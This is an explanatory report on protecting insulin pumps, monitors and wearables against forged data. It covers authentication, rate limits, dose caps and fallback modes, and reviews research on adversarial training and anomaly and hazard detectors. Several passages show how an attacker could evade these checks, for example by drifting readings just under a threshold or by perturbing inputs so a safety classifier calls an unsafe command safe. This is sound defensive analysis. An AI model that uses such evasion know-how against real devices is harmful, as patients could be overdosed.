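An insulin pump can receive a forged glucose reading without harming the patient. Its software can reject the reading, limit how much insulin the pump delivers in response, or temporarily ignore glucose readings and deliver insulin at a preset rate. Designers need all of these protections, because an attack that gets past one may still fail against another.

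The evidence comes mostly from FDA recommendations and manufacturers' manuals. The manuals describe precisely what a pump does when its sensor stops transmitting, but they are weaker evidence of what it would do under attack.

### Checking who sent the data

In the worked example, the patient's glucose is steady at 100 mg/dL, and an attacker changes a sensor reading to 190 on its way to the dosing software. Message authentication prevents this. The sensor and the pump share a secret key, k, and the sensor adds a short code to every reading:

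code = MAC(k, counter, reading)

A message authentication code (MAC) is a value that nobody can feasibly work out without the key. The pump calculates its own code for each message and compares it with the code sent with the message. If someone has changed a reading from 100 to 190, the codes differ and the pump discards the reading. A counter rises by one with each message, so the pump also discards a genuine message that an attacker recorded earlier and resends. The counter would have stopped the replayed commands that worked on Medtronic's older pumps.

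The FDA recommends both measures in its February 2026 guidance and cites the link between a CGM and an automated insulin pump as a case where authentication is especially important. It warns manufacturers not to rely on cyclic redundancy checks, which are numbers that devices calculate from a message to detect errors caused by radio noise. The calculation involves no secret, so an attacker who changes the reading can calculate a new number to match.

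Authentication protects a device only while its key stays secret. The FDA advises against making keys from serial numbers, because patients may reveal a serial number when they ask for help with a device. Radcliffe used a serial number to take control of an insulin pump in 2011. The FDA also advises against storing a master key on every device, because someone who took one pump apart to get the key could attack all the others.

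An attacker who controls the equipment that produces the authentication code can authenticate false data. For example, if a phone relays readings and adds its own code, malicious software on the phone can change a reading before adding the code. A compromised phone cannot alter the MiniMed Flex's readings this way because, according to MiniMed's technical guide, the sensor transmits directly to the pump, which runs the dosing algorithm itself. However, the patient also uses the phone to order insulin.

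### Checking software and models before they run

An attacker who can replace the dosing software does not need to forge readings. Digital signatures make replacing the software much harder. The manufacturer signs each update with a private key that it keeps secret, and the device holds a matching public key that can check signatures but not create them. If the signature is missing or wrong, the device does not install the update.

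The FDA recommends checking software, firmware and configuration again before they run. In a typical secure start-up, each program checks the next one before it runs, starting with a small program that nobody can alter. A signature check would have stopped the Contec monitor from running whatever files it found at a network address. Checking the configuration matters too, because the attack on B. Braun's pump changed stored settings.

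The FDA does not mention trained models in this recommendation, but manufacturers have no good reason to protect a model file less than the firmware.

The signature should also cover the version number. Otherwise an attacker could install an old but genuine version that has a known flaw. The FDA advises against allowing downgrades unless they are absolutely necessary for safety. For example, if a new arrhythmia model turned out to miss dangerous rhythms, the manufacturer could sign a special permission to return to the previous model.

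A signature shows who approved a file but does not show that the file is good. If someone poisoned the training data, the manufacturer might sign the faulty model in good faith, and every device would accept it.

Some attackers get in with a stolen password instead. Least privilege limits the damage by giving each user and program only the access it needs. In the FDA's example, someone who steals a patient's login should not be able to change dose settings reserved for clinicians. Similarly, a server that sends drug libraries to a hospital pump does not need access to the pump's motor calibration. But least privilege would not have stopped the woman who overdosed her partner with his own remote control, because the remote was designed to order insulin.

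### When authentic data is false

The FDA acknowledges that authentication does not make data valid. A sensor adds a correct authentication code to every reading, including a false one caused by electromagnetic interference.

Ordinary medicines can have the same effect. MiniMed warns that paracetamol can falsely raise the readings of the Simplera Sync, one of the two sensors that work with the Flex, and cause the pump to deliver too much insulin. Hydroxyurea, a drug for some cancers and sickle cell anaemia, also raises the readings, and MiniMed tells people taking it not to use the sensor. Taking more than 1,000 mg of vitamin C can falsely raise the readings of the other sensor, the Instinct.

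MiniMed advises patients who take paracetamol to set a temporary glucose target of 150 mg/dL for up to eight hours, or for as long as their clinician recommends. It also advises them to use fingerprick readings to calculate meal and correction doses.

In the worked example, raising the target from 110 to 150 means glucose heads towards 150 − 90 = 60 instead of 20, which is still too low but much less dangerous. The higher target helps whether the error comes from a medicine or an attacker, but someone has to suspect a problem before turning it on.

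### Checking whether a reading makes sense

A range check would catch a false glucose reading of 5,000 mg/dL but not one of 190. A limit on the rate of change is more useful. Suppose, for illustration, that the software rejects any change faster than 4 mg/dL per minute and the sensor reports every five minutes. Consecutive readings can then differ by at most 20 mg/dL, so the software would reject a jump from 100 to 190.

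An attacker who knows the rule can raise the readings gradually, to 115, 130, 145, 160, 175 and finally 190. Each forged reading passes because the rise is only 3 mg/dL per minute, and after 30 minutes the software has the same false value as before.

A stricter limit would catch this drift but would also reject some genuine readings. The Flex's optional alert for rapidly rising glucose has a default threshold of 3 mg/dL per minute, so MiniMed evidently expects some patients to reach that rate. The limit of 4 mg/dL per minute still slows the attack, because adding 90 mg/dL takes at least 90 / 4 = 22.5 minutes, during which the patient or the software might notice something else wrong.

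For example, the software could check whether the patient has reported a meal. A glucose rise of 90 mg/dL without a reported meal is suspicious, but people often forget to report meals. Trained detectors can look for more complicated patterns, but they also make mistakes.

Rejecting a true reading can also hurt someone. If a patient's glucose really is falling very fast, a rate limit could discard the readings that should stop the insulin. A safer design lets a doubtful low reading reduce insulin and sound an alarm immediately, but requires confirmation before a doubtful high reading increases insulin. The dosing adviser d-Nav already handles low and high readings in much this way.

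### Getting a second measurement

A fingerprick test is a good way to confirm a doubtful CGM reading. The Flex has no wireless link to a glucose meter, so the patient has to type in the result. This is inconvenient, but it means an attacker who controls the sensor's radio link cannot forge the confirmation.

MiniMed explains that the system uses every fingerprick entry to adjust the Simplera Sync's readings, so a mistaken or malicious entry could still distort later readings. With the Instinct, the system uses the entry to check its performance.

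If two sensors disagree, software can detect the problem but cannot determine which one is wrong. With a third sensor, it can use the middle value. If the readings are 98, 102 and 190, the software uses 102, and an attacker who changes only the third reading cannot push the result above 102.

Few patients would want to wear three glucose sensors, so comparing sensor readings is more practical when a device already measures the same thing in different ways. A bedside monitor can get a pulse from both the ECG electrodes and the finger clip. An infusion pump can check its drop counter against its motor speed.

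Extra sensors help only if the same problem does not affect them all. For example, two Simplera Sync sensors could both read too high after a dose of paracetamol, and an attacker who controls a phone that relays readings from two different sensors can forge both sets of readings.

### Limiting the dose

A dose limit works even if the software has accepted a false reading. For example, a pump might deliver no more than 0.5 units of extra insulin until a fingerprick confirms that glucose is high. If one unit lowers the patient's glucose by 50 mg/dL, half a unit lowers it by about 25 mg/dL. These figures, also used in the table, are illustrative and not a guide to treatment.

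| Forged readings | Protection | Extra insulin | Glucose heads towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump from 100 to 190 | None | 1.6 units | 20 mg/dL |
| Jump from 100 to 190 | Rate limit | None | 100 mg/dL |
| Rise to 190 over 30 minutes | Rate limit | 1.6 units | 20 mg/dL |
| Rise to 190 over 30 minutes | Rate limit and dose cap | 0.5 units | 75 mg/dL |

During the slow rise, the software recalculates the dose every five minutes and subtracts the insulin it has already given. The total is 0.1 units at a forged reading of 115 and 0.4 units at 130. It would be 0.7 units at 145, so the cap takes effect 15 minutes into the attack.

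The cap applies to the running total, including insulin that is still working from earlier doses. FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers devices that measure a patient and adjust treatment automatically. It similarly advises manufacturers to consider limiting the highest and lowest delivery, how quickly delivery changes, and the total over time, including any drug to which the body has not yet responded.

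Half a unit of insulin would be too much for some patients. If one unit lowers a small child's glucose by 200 mg/dL, half a unit lowers it by 100. To lower it by no more than 25 mg/dL, the dose would have to be capped at 25 / 200 = 0.125 units. And if the high reading is correct, the capped dose would bring an adult at 190 mg/dL down only to about 165 until someone did a fingerprick test.

The limits on real pumps are often much higher, because people need large doses for meals. The Flex has a default maximum of 10 units for a single dose (bolus), and users can raise it to 25. Ten units is more than six times the dose that endangers the patient in the example, so such a limit is better at stopping gross errors and abuse than smaller dangerous doses. The woman who gave her partner 24.5 units would have needed at least three commands under a 10-unit limit, which would have given him more time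 to notice.

The Flex also prompts the user for a fingerprick reading if its automatic mode has delivered insulin at the maximum rate for seven hours. This can help if a sensor is failing, but an attacker could do serious harm much sooner.

### Keeping the limits out of reach

If the same program calculates the dose and enforces the limit, an attacker who breaks into it can change both. Hospira's pumps had a related weakness in their drug libraries.

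The FDA recommends designs that protect critical functions even when an attacker has compromised part of the device. Options include running programs in separate compartments and using a protected area of the processor. A manufacturer can go further by using two processors. One handles the radio links and runs the model, while the other drives the motor and enforces the dose limits. The second processor accepts only a few simple requests, such as "deliver 0.1 units".

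This arrangement would also protect the motor from a network flood like the one that disrupted Lu and colleagues' syringe pump. An attacker who controlled the first processor could still send permitted requests, but the total would stay within the cap.

Companies can also split these functions across products. Mitra and colleagues describe an FDA framework that treats the pump, the glucose sensor and the dosing controller as separate parts that can work with other manufacturers' products. Five of the seven insulin systems they compared contained parts with this status. A pump maker can set limits that apply whichever controller the patient chooses, but each connection between products is another point attackers can target.

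### Asking a person

Many devices rely on a patient or nurse to catch a bad recommendation. This works badly if the person sees only the data the software used. For example, a patient has no reason to refuse an insulin pump's prompt "Deliver 1.6 units?" when it appears beside a false glucose reading of 190 mg/dL. Prompting the patient to do a fingerprick test gives them a separate measurement to compare with that reading.

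People also become less watchful when a machine usually gets things right. The FDA asks manufacturers to plan for automation bias (the tendency to believe an automated system without checking it) and for the loss of skills that people no longer practise. A device that asks for confirmation every hour will probably train its user to press "yes" without checking. Devices should ask rarely, and if nobody answers, they should withhold the extra insulin but continue the patient's usual supply.

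The FDA warns that an automated device can hide a patient's deterioration by changing the treatment to keep a vital sign stable, so the usual alarm doesn't go off. For instance, if a pump keeps raising a drug dose to hold blood pressure steady, the pressure on the monitor looks normal. The FDA recommends showing staff how much drug the device has delivered. This information could also reveal an attack if the dose keeps rising for no clear medical reason.

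### Fallback modes for pumps

A fallback mode is a simpler way of working that a device enters when it detects a fault. In the FDA's example, a device whose sensor is disconnected keeps delivering a drug at a preset level. It shows the user why it changed mode, how much drug it has given and how to fix the problem.

Insulin pumps already keep treating safely when their data cannot be trusted. They deliver a steady background supply of insulin, called basal insulin, which automated systems adjust as glucose changes. ADCES (2026), an American association of diabetes educators, compared how five product lines respond when the pump stops receiving glucose sensor readings.

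| System | After the readings stop | If they do not return |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMed 780G | Fixed basal rate that the algorithm chooses | Programmed basal rate, unless the user enters a fingerprick reading in time |
| Omnipod 5 | Fixed basal rate that the algorithm chooses, after 20 minutes | The same rate continues |
| Tandem t:slim X2 and Mobi | Programmed basal rate, after 20 minutes | The same programme continues |
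| twiist | Programmed basal rate, within 30 minutes | The same programme continues |
| iLet | Automatic doses based on fingerprick readings that the user enters | No insulin after 72 hours |

Tandem Diabetes Care's *Using Personal Profiles with Control-IQ Technology* states that the programmed rate cannot exceed 3 units an hour while the sensor is disconnected. The newer MiniMed Flex delivers a fixed rate for up to four hours and then switches to manual mode.

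These fallbacks work well when the connection is lost or the radio signal is jammed. They protect much less against forged readings, because readings keep arriving and nothing obvious triggers a change of mode. A manufacturer could partly solve this by having the pump treat any reading that fails an authentication or plausibility check as missing. The pump would then ignore a single bad reading but enter its fallback mode after 20 minutes of bad readings.

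Some pumps also react to suspicious readings. According to ADCES, the 780G can switch to its fixed rate when it detects a possible problem with the sensor's accuracy. The Flex prompts for a fingerprick test if its readings may be lower than the patient's true glucose, but the forged reading in the worked example is higher than the true glucose.

#### Where the fallback rate comes from

The choice of fallback rate matters if an attack has lasted for days. The Omnipod 5 calculates its basal rate from the patient's total daily insulin and updates it whenever the patient changes the disposable pump. The Flex estimates its fixed rate from past insulin delivery and glucose readings. False high glucose readings could therefore raise the insulin total and then the fallback rate, so the pump might deliver too much insulin even after it stops using the sensor.

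A rate programmed by a clinician does not have this weakness, although it may be out of date if the patient's needs have changed. A sensible compromise would be to let the algorithm choose the rate but keep it within a range the clinician has set.

Restarting a pump may remove an attacker's software, but the pump may not have enough information to resume automatic dosing safely straight away. For example, after some power losses and software errors, the Flex loses its record of the insulin still working in the patient's body, and MiniMed makes the patient wait five hours before using the automatic mode again.

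### Why stopping can be dangerous

Turning off an insulin pump in response to an attack can endanger the patient. A person with type 1 diabetes makes little or no insulin, so without any from the pump, glucose and ketones can rise to life-threatening levels within hours.

The Flex therefore limits how long a low sensor reading can stop insulin in manual mode. After two hours, the pump resumes the basal rate even if the reading is still low. The feature that stops insulin is then unavailable for 30 minutes if the patient responds promptly to the alert, or for four hours if the patient does not respond.

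An attacker who continuously forged low readings could still exploit these rules. If the patient promptly dismissed every alert, the pump could stop basal insulin for two hours out of every two and a half, or 80 per cent of the time. If the patient slept through the alerts, the pump could stop it for two hours out of every six. The patient who responds would therefore get less insulin, but would also have more chances to do a fingerprick test and discover the problem.

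The iLet, by contrast, has no manual mode or programmed basal rate to fall back on. After 72 hours without a sensor, it stops delivering insulin, though it displays recent dose totals that can help someone plan injections. ADCES calls a backup plan for delivering insulin "vital" if the interruption could last longer than 72 hours.

The safe response for a hospital pump depends on the drug. Stopping a drug that maintains blood pressure can endanger a patient within minutes, so the pump should usually continue at the last rate a clinician confirmed rather than the most recent rate, which an attacker may have changed. With an opioid painkiller, which can stop a patient's breathing, it may be safer to pause and call a nurse.

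### Fallback modes for monitors

A monitor can lose its predictive model and still be useful. According to an FDA summary reproduced by Innolitics, the Acumen Hypotension Prediction Index score shows how likely a patient's average blood pressure is to drop below 65 mmHg for one minute within the next 15 minutes. The monitor sounds a high-priority alarm when the score goes above 85.

The system also measures the average pressure directly. It recalculates both the score and the pressure every 20 seconds, according to NICE, which advises England's health service. If the model file failed its signature check, the monitor could turn off the score, tell the staff, and keep a simple alarm for pressure below 65.

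Staff would lose some warning time, but how much is unclear. In one study on BD's list of research on the product, alarms based on the score and alarms based on current pressure predicted low pressure during surgery about equally well. Other research on the list reports that the score predicts future low pressure well. If the first study is right, a simple alarm based on current pressure is a very good substitute for the score.

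The FDA also assumes that staff have other information. It cleared a version of the index as an "adjunctive" indicator (FDA, 2023). Under the regulation, reproduced in AGORA's *Adjunctive predictive cardiovascular indicator*, such a device is not intended to direct treatment on its own.

This fallback works when the model is faulty but not when the pressure signal is false. The score and the average pressure come from the same line in the patient's artery, so an attacker who forged that signal could falsify both. A cuff on the arm would provide a separate measurement, although less often.

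The simple alarm should run on the bedside monitor so that it still sounds if the hospital network fails. Outsiders should not be able to change its limit, as they could on the older Dräger monitors. If a monitor normally sends a message every few seconds, the nurses' station should warn staff when the messages stop, instead of leaving the last normal heart rate on the screen.

### Fallback modes for wearables

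A wearable that only gives information can usually stop safely if the wearer knows it has stopped. If a watch's pulse data cannot be trusted, the watch should display "no reading" rather than an old result or a guess. This is especially important for features that notify the wearer only when something is wrong. Someone who receives no warning of atrial fibrillation may assume that the watch has checked and found a normal rhythm, when it has not checked.

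A device can also show a measurement without using it for treatment. On the Flex, a sensor reading sometimes appears on the home screen but not in the dose calculator because, according to MiniMed, the system has classed it as unsuitable for calculating a dose. The patient can still see roughly what the sensor measures, but the calculator does not automatically use the doubtful reading to work out an insulin dose.

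If a wearable controls a pump, it should report a missing reading with a distinct message that triggers the pump's fallback mode. If a programmer encoded the missing reading as zero instead, the pump's software could treat it as extremely low glucose and stop the insulin.

### Getting access in an emergency

Strict authentication can keep out people trying to help the patient. A patient may arrive at a hospital unconscious, with a locked phone and a pump the staff have never seen. An attacker could also deliberately enter wrong passwords until a device locks out its real users.

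The FDA leaves the solution to manufacturers but suggests that some commands should require a physical action, such as pressing a switch on the device. In another of its examples, a clinician's programming unit could gain extra privileges when someone holds it close enough to the device to connect by near-field communication, the short-range radio used in contactless payment cards. A transmitter across the room could not make that connection.

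Requiring physical access protects well against a stranger on the internet but does little against an abusive partner in the same house, so the emergency mode should be limited. It might let anyone stop a dose or read the recent delivery history, but require a clinician's login to increase a dose. The extra access should end automatically after a short time, and the device should record what happened. These restrictions would limit the harm from misuse and leave evidence for investigators, though they would not prevent every misuse.

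Anyone who can reach a patient can already cut off their insulin by disconnecting the pump's tube, so letting anyone stop the pump is less reckless than it may seem. After someone stops it, the pump should alert the patient and keep reminding them that they are receiving no insulin.

The FDA advises manufacturers to weigh the benefits and risks before letting a security event, such as a suspected break-in, change how a device works. For example, a hospital pump that detects repeated failed logins can block remote changes and notify staff while continuing the current infusion. If the pump shut down instead, an attacker could stop a patient's treatment by repeatedly entering the wrong password.

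Sometimes the best backup is equipment with no software. MiniMed tells Flex users to keep an emergency kit with insulin, a syringe, dosing instructions and blood glucose testing supplies. An attacker cannot tamper with a syringe over the internet, but the patient needs to have the kit nearby and know how much to inject.

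## How well do attack detectors and robust training work?

Besides fixed rules such as dose caps and rate limits, researchers have built defences that learn from data. Some researchers train the medical model on examples altered by attacks to make it more resistant to them. Others leave the model unchanged and add an anomaly detector, which flags unusual readings before the model uses them, or a runtime monitor, which checks the pump's commands and blocks dangerous ones.

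In experiments, these defences have usually stopped more attacks than simpler methods did. But the attacker in most of those experiments knew nothing about the defence, and the insulin monitors protected simulated patients. No published study appears to have tested any of these defences on a commercial pump or bedside monitor.

### Training on attacked examples

Ordinary training makes a model's loss small on genuine recordings. Adversarial training chooses the model's internal numbers, θ, to make the loss small on the worst version of each recording that an attacker could produce within the limit e:

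choose θ to minimise the average of max L(f(x + d), y), with no value in d larger than e in either direction

Engineers take a batch of ECGs, compute an attack on each one, keep the correct diagnoses as labels and train the model on the altered recordings, often mixed with the originals. They compute new attacks for every batch, because an attack on the old model may not fool the updated one. In 2019, Han and colleagues suggested both training on attacked examples and making networks rely on coarser features of the ECG.

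Adding random noise to the training data is a poor substitute for adversarial training. In *Lightweight MobileNetV1+GRU for ECG Biometric Authentication*, Rai and Kafley (2025) trained a network to identify wearers by heartbeat, using recordings with added noise. An attack using the fast gradient sign method still cut its accuracy from 96.82 per cent to as low as 0.80 per cent. The network checks identity rather than health, but it takes the same kind of signal as an arrhythmia classifier.

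Later work varies which examples to use. *Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2025), which concerns children born with heart defects, concentrates on borderline ECGs, where a small alteration can change the diagnosis. *ECG-ATK-GAN* (2021) instead builds the protection into the classifier's design, and reports more accurate diagnoses than other recent models under six attacks on two public ECG collections.

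Jia and Liao propose training on their disease-like forgeries as well. But if a forged ECG really resembles a heart attack and is labeled "normal", the network may learn to ignore a sign of real heart attacks.

Adversarial training has other drawbacks. Elnawawy and colleagues note that it often makes a model less accurate on genuine data. In *Robustness Testing of Data and Knowledge Driven Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Zhou, Kouzel and Alemzadeh (2022) add that adversarial examples take a lot of computation to produce and cannot cover every method an attacker might use.

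### What a certified bound covers

Some methods can prove that no change below a certain size will alter a model's answer. In randomised smoothing, a computer adds random noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an ECG, classifies each copy and takes the most common diagnosis. If at least a share p of such copies gets that diagnosis, it cannot change while the total size of d stays below

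R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

The total size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, measured in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of a bell curve lies.

With σ = 0.1 millivolts and p = 99 per cent, R is 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.233 millivolts for the whole recording. Spread evenly over the 9,000 points of a 30-second ECG, that allows a change of 0.233 / √9,000, or about 0.0025 millivolts, at each point. Jia and Liao found that even changes of 0.01 millivolts were too small for one forgery to work across many patients, and they allowed changes of up to 0.1 or 0.2 millivolts. More noise would increase R, but it would also obscure the heartbeat.

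Robustness guarantees cover only changes to a signal up to a fixed size. A guarantee for changes of up to 20 mg/dL does not apply when an attacker changes a glucose reading from 100 to 190 mg/dL. If an attacker substitutes another person's ECG, a guarantee applies to the substitute, and the model will consistently give the patient that person's diagnosis.

### Detectors that flag unusual readings

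An anomaly detector learns what genuine data looks like and flags anything that differs too much from it. In May 2025 Elnawawy and colleagues tested three detectors on glucose data. The k-nearest neighbours method (kNN) compares a new reading with the seven most similar ones in its training data. A one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around the genuine data. MAD-GAN trains two neural networks against each other, one to produce realistic sequences and one to spot fakes, then scores how poorly a new sequence fits the genuine data.

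Recall is the share of forged readings that a detector flags, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct.

Training on everyone's data can make a detector too tolerant. If some patients often have a glucose level of 190 mg/dL, a forged 190 looks ordinary. The researchers therefore attacked the recorded data of 12 people with type 1 diabetes and gave each moment a risk score:

R = S × Z

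Z is the squared difference between the glucose forecasts with and without the attack. S is a severity weight that ranges from 64, when the attack makes low glucose look high, to 2, when it makes normal glucose look low. The researchers chose these weights themselves because they had no access to specialists. They then grouped patients by how their scores changed over time and trained the detectors only on the three patients least affected by the attack.

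Training on selected patients instead of all 12 raised recall by 27.5 per cent for kNN and 16.8 per cent for the SVM. These increases are relative, so a recall of 50 per cent would become about 64 per cent with kNN. Precision fell by 5 per cent for kNN and rose by 7.5 per cent for the SVM. MAD-GAN caught every forged reading with either training set, so the only benefit was that it needed 75 per cent less training data. A manufacturer might therefore gain more from using a better detector than from selecting which patients to train on.

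#### ROAST

In March 2026, the team extended the method and called the new version ROAST. It adds forged readings from the less vulnerable patients to the training data to keep the detector from becoming too strict. Elnawawy and colleagues tested it on glucose, mortality and sepsis data, with four attacks and five detectors.

The main comparison used the search program URET against three detectors on each of the three datasets. Recall rose by 16.2 per cent on average, but more than half of that gain came from one of the nine combinations, the SVM on the mortality data, where recall rose by 89.8 per cent. The average gain for the other eight was about 7 per cent. A simple range check would have caught the forged pacemaker rates in the mortality data. With the fast gradient sign method, the average gain was only 3.9 per cent.

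Leaving the more vulnerable patients out of the training data did not, on average, leave them less protected. The detectors caught 71 per cent of attacks on these patients, up from 65 per cent with ordinary training, and 72 per cent of attacks on the less vulnerable group.

That comparison covers missed attacks but not false alarms. Elnawawy and colleagues attribute kNN's lower precision on glucose data to extra false alarms on genuine readings from the excluded patients. These patients tend to have glucose levels that are often too high or too low, so they face the greatest risk if a device rejects a true reading.

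#### Bedside and wearable signals

*DSTAN-Med* (Hasan, Islam and Hossain, 2026) describes a detector that examines six signals at once. One part of the network compares the signals with each other, and another follows them over time. The researchers trained it on four kinds of labelled forgery: sudden spikes, frozen readings, gradual drifts and constant shifts. Each forgery altered only one signal.

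The study used 3,643 intensive care records, 22,317 recordings of bedside waveforms such as ECG, and data from 15 healthy volunteers who wore chest and wrist sensors. Across the three datasets, its detector caught on average 7.4 to 8.3 percentage points more attacks than TranAD, the next-best detector. On the intensive care records, with several kinds of attack mixed together, it caught 84.3 per cent of attacks with a precision of 91.2 per cent. The wearable result is the least reliable because the test set contained only 15 per cent of the volunteers, or two or three people.

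A final filter cancels an alarm if every signal is within plausible limits and none has changed too fast. This removes false alarms, but it also lets an attacker avoid detection by keeping forged signals within those limits. For the bedside waveforms, the filter accepts any heart rate between 20 and 300 beats a minute and lets it change by up to 5 beats a minute at each step, with 25 steps a second. A forged heart rate could climb from 60 to 185 in one second, and the filter would cancel any alarm as long as the other signals stayed within their own limits.

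Hasan and colleagues argue that an attacker on the network knows too little about the patient to stay within the limits while deceiving staff, but staying within limits this wide takes very little knowledge. Hasan and colleagues also report that the filter hardly affected the share of attacks caught, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that accepts most small, steady shifts.

### Three false alarms a day

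A continuous glucose monitor that reports every five minutes produces 288 readings a day. A detector that wrongly flags 1 per cent of genuine readings therefore raises

288 × 0.01 = 2.88

false alarms a day, or more than 1,000 a year, even if no attack ever comes. On average, one of them would fall within eight hours of sleep.

Real attacks would be very hard to notice among so many false alarms. Suppose one user in 1,000 is attacked each year, the attack lasts an hour and forges 12 readings, and the detector catches 90 per cent of those readings. The 1,000 users would receive about 11 correct alarms and 1.05 million false ones that year, so about one alarm in 97,000 would be real. To keep false alarms below one a month per user, the detector could wrongly flag only about 0.01 per cent of readings.

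If errors were independent, waiting for three suspicious readings in a row before raising an alarm would reduce false alarms to about one every nine and a half years, because the chance of three consecutive errors would be one in a million. But a sensor that has slipped out of place can produce odd readings for hours. Waiting also gives the attacker at least ten more minutes.

This problem can be hard to see in published scores because the test data contains so many attacks. In *DSTAN-Med*, an attack can begin at any step with a probability of 5 per cent, and the detector examines windows of 15 steps, so at least 54 per cent of windows contain an attack. At that proportion, the detector's precision of 91.2 per cent and recall of 84.3 per cent imply that it wrongly flags about 9 per cent of clean windows.

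The settings in *ROAST* would be even less practical. Several detectors set the alarm threshold at the midpoint of the training scores, so a detector trained only on genuine data flags about half of that data. At that rate, a person using a glucose monitor would get 144 false alarms a day. Elnawawy and colleagues kept the settings fixed to isolate the effect of their training method, which is reasonable for a comparison. A product would need a different threshold and would then miss more attacks.

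#### Alarm fatigue

Hospitals already have experience with alarms that are usually false, and Elnawawy and colleagues cite two studies of the problem. In 2014, Barbara Drew's team reported that five intensive care units produced 187 audible alarms per bed per day over 31 days. Almost 89 per cent of the 12,671 arrhythmia alarms the team checked were false. In 2015, Christopher Bonafide's team reported that nurses at a children's hospital responded to alarms more slowly when they had been exposed to more alarms that required no action.

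Neither study involved attack detectors, and three alarms a day is far fewer than 187, but a patient at home has no colleague to share them with. Elnawawy and colleagues (2025) treat false alarms as less serious than missed attacks, which is fair for any single reading. After months of false alarms, though, a patient may ignore the detector or turn it off, losing its protection.

Detectors can reduce the burden by raising an alarm only for changes large enough to matter. *Monitoring Time Series for Relevant Changes* (2025) applies this idea to data from a volunteer with an automated insulin pump, whose glucose never stayed at dangerous levels long enough to cause harm. Standard methods detected changes in the data, but the new method raised no alarms at a threshold its developers considered practically meaningful. Because this test used a single uneventful record, it doesn't show whether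 the method would catch an attack.

### Monitors that predict harm

A runtime monitor can check whether the pump's command is safe rather than whether a reading looks odd. *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) starts with medical rules, such as the rule that ordering more insulin is unsafe when glucose is below target and falling.

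The rules need thresholds, such as how much insulin may still be active in the body, and these differ between patients. The researchers made simulated pumps malfunction, recorded the moments that led to danger, and fitted each threshold by minimising the average of

e^(−r) + r − 1 / (1 + e^(−2r))

Here r is the margin by which a dangerous moment falls inside the rule. The penalty grows exponentially when the rule misses the moment, which makes r negative, but only in proportion to r when the rule is looser than necessary. The fitted threshold is therefore tight but rarely misses a recorded dangerous moment.

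The team tested the monitor on 20 simulated patients, with two control algorithms and 882 faults or attacks per patient. Each simulation covered about 12 hours without meals or exercise. Without the monitor, about 34 per cent of the simulations in one simulator and 39 per cent in the other became hazardous. In the first simulator, this share ranged from 6.7 to 92.4 per cent across patients.

The monitor predicted hazards about two hours ahead on average. The table compares its results with those of three alternatives when each could also correct the insulin dose.

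| Monitor | Hazards prevented | New hazards caused by false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Medical rules with learned thresholds | 54.0% | 8 |
| Decision tree | 40.3% | 227 |
| Neural network | 39.0% | 177 |
| Physiological model | 4.3% | 123 |

The rule-based monitor detected nearly all hazards but prevented only about half of them, because an insulin pump can stop giving insulin but cannot remove what it has already delivered.

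The detector wrongly flagged about 1 per cent of individual readings or fewer, but it raised a false alarm in 10 to 12 per cent of simulations. If that second rate carried over to real nights, a user would get a false alarm about three nights a month.

#### KnowSafe

*KnowSafe* (Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues, 2023) added two neural networks that predict glucose and active insulin, one for the next 30 minutes and the other for the next two hours. Training penalizes both networks for forecasts that change faster than glucose and insulin levels can in the body. If predicted glucose is unsafe (below 70 or above 180 mg/dL), the software plans a gradual return to normal and calculates the doses needed.

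When the researchers reran 6,545 hazardous simulations, KnowSafe returned glucose to its target range in 92.8 per cent of them, compared with 50.9 per cent for rules alone and 52.7 per cent for a similar learned system without medical rules. Glucose never fell below 54 mg/dL. Another learned system returned glucose to range in 85.4 per cent, but it also intervened in 96.9 per cent of the simulations that would not have become hazardous. KnowSafe intervened in 5.4 per cent of those and caused no new hazards.

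KnowSafe's forecasts were less accurate for real patients than for simulated ones. Its typical error was 6.35 mg/dL on data from a clinical trial with 45 people, compared with 0.38 and 2.85 mg/dL for the short-term forecasts in the two simulators. The researchers could not let the software change real patients' doses, so the figure of 92.8 per cent applies only to simulated patients.

Another gap is that the simulations included no meals. *Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security* (2026) describes a newer monitor for cases where a patient has eaten but received no insulin for the meal. An unannounced meal raises glucose unexpectedly, and a forged reading can make glucose appear to rise in the same way, so a monitor has to distinguish the two before it withholds insulin.

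Both hazard monitors from Zhou's team mainly address attacks inside the dosing software and assume that the monitor receives true sensor readings. They are not designed to stop the attack in the worked example. If an attacker changes a glucose reading from 100 to 190 on the radio link, the monitor also receives 190, and extra insulin appears appropriate.

Zhou and colleagues tried to close this gap by checking the readings first. Their check adds up the differences between the actual and expected readings:

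S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + δ − b)

δ is the latest difference, b is an allowance for normal error, and an alarm sounds when S passes a threshold. Suppose that b is 5, the threshold is 25, and the software expects each reading to equal the last. If an attacker raises the readings by 15 mg/dL each time, S goes from 10 to 20 to 30, and the alarm sounds at the third forged reading. A limit of 20 mg/dL per reading would have let the same rise through.

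When the sensor data was false and this check was in place, KnowSafe succeeded in 88.7 per cent of cases. But glucose fell below 70 mg/dL in 3.5 per cent of the simulations, five times as often as with true readings.

### When the attacker knows about the defence

An attacker who knew the allowance in that example could raise the readings by exactly 5 mg/dL at each step. S would stay at zero, and the readings would reach 190 after 18 steps, or 90 minutes. Software that also tracks how much insulin the pump has delivered would predict falling glucose, which would make the drift easier to spot. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations, small shifts did not change the doses enough to cause harm.

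Another test of KnowSafe gave the attacker full knowledge of the defence. The attacker paused whenever continuing would have triggered an alarm, and glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL in every simulation. Two alternative defences failed in 2,958 and 5,026 simulations. This is better evidence than most papers offer, but the attacker chose only when to pause and did not compute false values to make the forecasts wrong.

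The team's earlier work suggests that such an attack could succeed. In 2022, Zhou and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method to attack neural networks that classify insulin commands as safe or unsafe. In one example, a tiny change to the inputs changed the classification from "unsafe", with 93 per cent confidence, to "safe", with almost 100 per cent confidence.

Adding medical rules to the training reduced the share of verdicts that changed under attack by up to 54.2 per cent on average. The effect on accuracy was mixed, although the researchers report no loss. On unaltered data, the F1 score rose for the simpler network but fell for the network with memory, from 0.93 to 0.86 in one simulator and from 0.95 to 0.90 in the other.

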